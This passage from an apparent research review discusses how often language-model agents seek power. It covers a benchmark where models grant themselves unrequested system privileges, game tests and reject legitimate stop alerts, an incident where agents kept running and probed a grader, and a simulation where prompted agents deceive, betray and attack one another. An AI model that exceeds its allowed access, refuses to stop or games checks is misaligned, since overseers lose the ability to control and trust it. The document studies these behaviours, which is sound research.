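The mining also gives no reason to rely on agents' restraint. It risked discovery for no clear gain, much as a short-range planner might take a machine without considering a later audit. The developers responded by writing tasks with similar temptations and creating examples of agents completing them safely, for use in further training.

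### How often agents take more than they need

Both incidents came to light because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. Measuring that requires tests in which researchers count every attempt. *Instrumental Choices*, which tests how inclined language-model agents are to pursue instrumental behaviours, appeared in May 2026, and another test followed in July.

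In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) made language models the administrators of an isolated Linux computer and told them to use no more access than each job required. In one task, the model has to create an account that lets an auditor read certain files. If the model also gives itself full control of the computer, that counts as power-seeking. Extra access would help in these tasks, but a model can finish them without it.

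The researchers tested seven models under four conditions, varying whether a model faced termination for passing too few tests and whether it was warned that people would look for shortcuts. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks under each condition, for 400 tasks per model and 2,800 in total.

An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. They also checked a sample of the unflagged tasks, found no missed cases and assumed that there were none in the rest. On that assumption, the judge wrongly flagged 11 of 2,760 harmless tasks, or 0.4%. Azarm and colleagues used this error rate to correct each model's score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correction lowered the rate from about 6% to 5.6%.

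| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest figure, which partly reflects confusion. It could see the names of later tasks, and after finishing one task, it often started the next without instructions, guessing what it had to do. Without this model, the average falls from 1.4% to 0.7%.

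The true rates could also be higher than the table shows. If the judge missed a case in 1% of the tasks it didn't flag, there would be about 67 cases instead of 40. Finding no cases in 400 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, even if the tasks were independent.

To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges, go beyond its tasks and keep running despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and human reviewers agreed. This positive control shows that the judge can detect power-seeking, but it is weaker evidence that the judge would catch small or well-disguised cases.

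A low rate per task can still matter over many tasks. At 1.4% per task, an agent that did 100 independent tasks would have a 76% chance of at least one incident. Most incidents would probably be minor. The most common kind was changing the computer more than the job required, and the average score for acquiring resources was only 0.87%.

Models sought power more often when they were struggling. The rate was 8.7% in tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, though confusion may explain part of it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It completed fewer tasks than most of the other models, but it also sought power least often.

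This matches the Hugging Face incident, which began with agents that couldn't finish their tasks and wouldn't stop. But SysAdmin's models worked alone for at most 25 turns per task, while some of OpenAI's agents ran for days alongside hundreds of others. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear. METR's time horizons suggest that agents are taking on much longer tasks.

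The low rates give some support to the argument for restraint, because the models almost never took the useful access available to them. But a model that can finish a job in five turns has little use for more access, so the rates may reflect a lack of need as much as caution. The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged seven tasks when models faced only the threat and 14 when they faced neither the threat nor the warning, though these numbers are too small to show that threats make models more careful.

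SysAdmin can't test the argument from depth, because nothing in the sandbox could lead to decisive power. But it adds to the evidence that shortcuts are more common than power grabs. GPT-5.2's average score was 0.084 for gaming the tests and 0.020 for power-seeking.

The results also depend on what counts as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent a model a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers put this behavior in a separate category. The models' stated reason was doubt that the alerts were genuine, which would be a sensible precaution against an impostor. But an agent that won't stop when a legitimate user tells it to has kept control of its work, whatever its reason.

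### Power-seeking without self-preservation

SysAdmin treats self-preservation as one form of power-seeking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, counted the two separately in a simulated community. The community began with 25 GPT-4o agents and three factories. Each day, the agents exchanged messages and decided where to work and whether to give resources away, attack someone or propose merging two factories. An agent that couldn't cover its daily needs died.

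The researchers used prompts to make agents hold or reject particular values, such as benevolence or power. GPT-5 then checked the logs for seven kinds of behaviour: betrayal, cooperation, deception, misinformation, power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy. Prompting agents to value power correlated with more betrayal and more deception (0.87 for each). It also correlated with more cooperation (0.67), perhaps because allies are useful to an agent that wants control. When the prompts removed benevolence, the population quickly collapsed.

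These agents needed little foresight to take from one another. They remembered only recent days and chose their actions one day at a time. In one case, an agent demanded resources from another, was refused, and attacked soon afterwards.

But the rules made such attacks unusually attractive. An attacker's chance of success depends on how much more it has than its target, and it loses nothing if the attack fails. An agent with eight units has an even chance of beating another with eight. If it wins, it takes everything, and its sixteen units give it a more than 99.9% chance of beating the next agent with eight. The simulation assumes that gains build on one another and that the main reason for restraint is absent, so it can't show that either assumption holds in the real world.

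The results better support Thorstad's point that an agent's values affect how it pursues its goals, since the same model behaved very differently under different prompts. They are more limited as evidence of unrequested behaviour. Nobody told the agents to attack, but the researchers told some of them to value power and included attacking in the list of actions. Zhang and colleagues caution that GPT-5's labels describe patterns of interaction and don't establish what the agents intended.

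Counting power-seeking and self-preservation separately is still useful, because an agent can seek power for a group without trying to preserve itself. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up their own runs so that others could learn more about the grader, while the group kept gaining access. A test only for shutdown avoidance would have missed them.
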